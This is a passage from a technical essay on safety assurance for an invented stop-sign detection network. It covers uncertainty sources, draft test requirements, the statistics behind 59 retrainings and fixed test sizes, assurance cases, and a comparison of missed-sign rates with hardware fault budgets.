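| Gaps in the training data | Report and watch | Nobody can test conditions that nobody has thought of |
| Random numbers drawn in use | Remove | This network doesn't need them |
| Random hardware faults | Bound and watch | Failure rates exist, but ageing changes them |
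| Late answers | Bound and watch | Tests can't include every load on the chip |
| Inputs outside the operating domain | Watch | No complete list exists to test against |
| The network's own misses | Bound and watch | Test results hold only for the roads sampled |

How each source of uncertainty is sorted depends on the product and the available technology. A system that used randomised smoothing would need its random numbers, so they would move from "remove" to "bound". Late answers could move from "bound" to "remove" on a chip where every step takes a fixed number of clock cycles.

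### Draft requirements for the stop-sign network

The limits below are invented, like the product.

| Requirement | Evidence | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Codes that identify each data file, software versions, processor type, seeds and generator states, and a log of every network trained | Parts of the training chosen by the assessor repeat bit for bit on the same type of machine |
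| Repeated training | 59 retrainings on the same data with seeds chosen by the assessor | Every network misses at most 5% of 1,000 test signs in snow |
| Agreement between chips | 100,000 pictures run on the laboratory computer and the car's chip | Raw scores differ by at most 0.01, and at most 30 decisions change |
| Hardware faults | Failure rates, fault injection and measured diagnostic coverage | At most 2 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours |
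| Execution time | 1,000 hours on a hot chip with all other programs running | Never more than three late pictures in a row, and a timer flags each one |
| Missed signs | Independent approaches, run on the car's chip, with signs not used to train or choose the network | 95% upper bound of at most one miss in 10,000 |
| Monitoring | Mapped stop signs where the driver stopped and the network reported nothing | The manufacturer investigates if the weekly count doubles in any region or weather |

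The assessor can check the records by repeating only part of the training. Hatta suggests rebuilding samples of the training for very large models, and the same method works here. With 200,000 images, batches of 64 and 100 passes, training takes 312,500 steps. If the team saves the full state of the program every 1,000 steps, the assessor can repeat three of these 1,000-step stretches with about 1% of the original computation. This would probably reveal that the team had used another dataset throughout, but it would have only about a 1% chance of catching a change confined to one stretch.

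The comparison between chips mainly catches mistakes in the conversion. The claim about missed signs doesn't depend on it, because the test for missed signs already runs on the car's chip. That test counts a sign as missed if the system reports it too late for the car to brake.

A thousand hours without a long delay support a limit of only about three such delays per 1,000 hours. This is a weak result, but the timer makes it more acceptable because the car can detect a late answer and warn the driver, which it can't do for a wrong answer.

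For missed signs, the team has to fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 30,000 approaches but, after a single miss, extends the test to 47,000, the number that supports the same bound with one miss. A network that misses exactly one sign in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test. It also has about a 15% chance of missing exactly one sign in the first 30,000, and then an 18% chance of missing none in the next 17,000. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.7%, so the team could no longer claim 95% confidence.

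Monitoring works quickly in a large fleet. Suppose the 100,000 cars now drive in cities with 20 stop signs an hour, ten times as many as in the earlier examples. They pass a billion signs a year, so a miss rate of one in 10,000 means about 1,900 misses a week. Even if the comparison with drivers' stops finds only 1% of these, the manufacturer gets about 19 reports a week. If the miss rate doubled, it would get about 38, which would hardly ever happen by chance. A problem confined to snow in one region could still go unnoticed in the total, which is why the draft calls for separate counts.

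### Why 59 retrainings

If a share q of all possible retrainings would pass, the chance that n independent retrainings all pass is qⁿ. The team wants to claim that q is at least 95%. If q were exactly 95%, the chance of a clean result should be no more than 5%:

0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

A run of 58 clean retrainings falls just short, so at least 59 are needed. For any other number n of clean retrainings, solving qⁿ = 0.05 for q gives the minimum pass rate that can be claimed.

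| Retrainings, all passing | Share of retrainings that would pass, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

Ten retrainings would be a lot for a research experiment, but even if all ten networks passed, the failure rate among retrained networks could still be a quarter. Requiring 59 passes in a row would also often reject good training recipes. A recipe whose networks pass 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of meeting that requirement. A standard could instead allow one failure in 93 retrainings, which supports the same claim.

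The pass criterion for each retraining has to be looser than the one for the final product. Even a network that misses only one sign in 30,000 has just a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 test approaches without a miss, so 59 such tests in a row without a miss would be practically impossible. With the draft's limit of 5% in snow, a network with a true miss rate of 3% would rarely fail by chance.

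The 59 runs are useful even without a limit, because the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of retrainings would do no worse than the worst of the 59. A standard could therefore require teams to publish their worst result even if no one has yet agreed what is acceptable.

Fewer runs are enough only if the team assumes how the results are distributed. The five networks in the earlier snow example had an average miss rate of 8%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If such results follow a bell curve, statistical tables give a factor of 4.2 for five runs, so the limit for 95% of retrainings is 8 + 4.2 × 5 = 29%. That is nearly twice the worst observed result of 15%, and five runs are too few to check whether the results follow a bell curve.

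Because all 59 networks learn from the same images, the count doesn't cover luck in the choice of data.

### From test results to an assurance case

A safety argument that relies on a passed test must explain why the test supports the claim. An assurance case does this by linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) builds on earlier work that separates confidence in the context, the evidence and the inference. For the stop-sign network, the context includes the mix of roads and weather, and the evidence includes the labels. The inference is that misses on test roads predict misses on customers' roads. A 95% bound covers only the sampling error in the evidence.

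Burton and Herd conclude that the safety argument needs both numbers and qualitative reasoning. Some methods combine everything into one confidence score, but they depend on values that people assign by judgement. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance formalise the safety argument for an object detector in automated valet parking, so that a program can calculate confidence in the argument and link that confidence to evidence from operation. Such a score could show which part of an argument has weakened since approval, but it would make a poor pass mark because two assessors could enter different judgements.

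Other projects have tried similar combinations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), about networks that combine vision, language and driving, refers to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system published with a complete safety case, so outsiders can examine its reasoning step by step. Slides from safe.trAIn (2025), a project on driverless regional trains, describe redundant designs and a quantitative evaluation of every approach in a virtual test field. The safety case then has to argue that the simulated railway resembles the real one. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti claim only that their extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" to closing the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems.

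### Missed signs and hardware faults in one budget

*CUBICS* notes that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required in industry. Even an incomplete budget can show where the largest risks are. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* gives exida's view that numerical targets have helped engineers focus on the weak parts of a system. Its example is an interim target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for an automated driving scenario on a highway.

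The draft requirements for missed signs and hardware faults give these figures at 20 signs an hour.

| | Missed signs | Undetected dangerous hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft | 1 in 10,000 signs | 2 in a billion hours |
| Per hour of driving | 0.002 | 0.000000002 |
| Whole fleet, per year | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The limit for missed signs is a million times the limit for hardware. It is also 100,000 times exida's highway target, so a driverless car could not meet a target that low by relying on this network alone.

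The two hourly figures don't count the same thing, though. A missed sign is one event, whereas a permanent fault in the chip could make the car miss every sign until someone notices. If that takes 100 hours of driving, one fault causes 2,000 missed signs. In the same unit, hardware then contributes

0.000000002 × 2,000 = 0.000004 missed signs per hour

and the network's limit is 500 times as large, not a million. Late pictures show the same problem. At the earlier rate of one in 71 hours, they are seven times as frequent as the misses the draft allows, but one late picture delays braking by about a tenth of a second at most.

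The figures also differ in kind, because the 0.002 is an upper bound and the hardware figure is usually an estimate of an average, built from failure rates and coverage. A test of 30,000 approaches without a miss gives the same bound whether the network misses one sign in 20,000 or one in ten million. Testing another 30,000 signs without a miss would halve the bound but would not make the car safer. Adding the two figures gives a number that is neither a 95% bound nor a best estimate of the total. To get a 95% bound on the total, a manufacturer needs a bound for each part, at a confidence above 95% so that all the bounds hold at once.

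The comparison is still clear enough to set priorities. Halving the chip's fault rate would prevent about two missed signs per million hours, while a map check that caught half of the network's misses would prevent up to 1,000. If the network's true miss rate were a hundred times lower than the bound, the map check would still prevent ten. Hardware would cause more missed signs than the network only if the network missed fewer than one sign in five million, and confirming that would take 15 million approaches without a miss.
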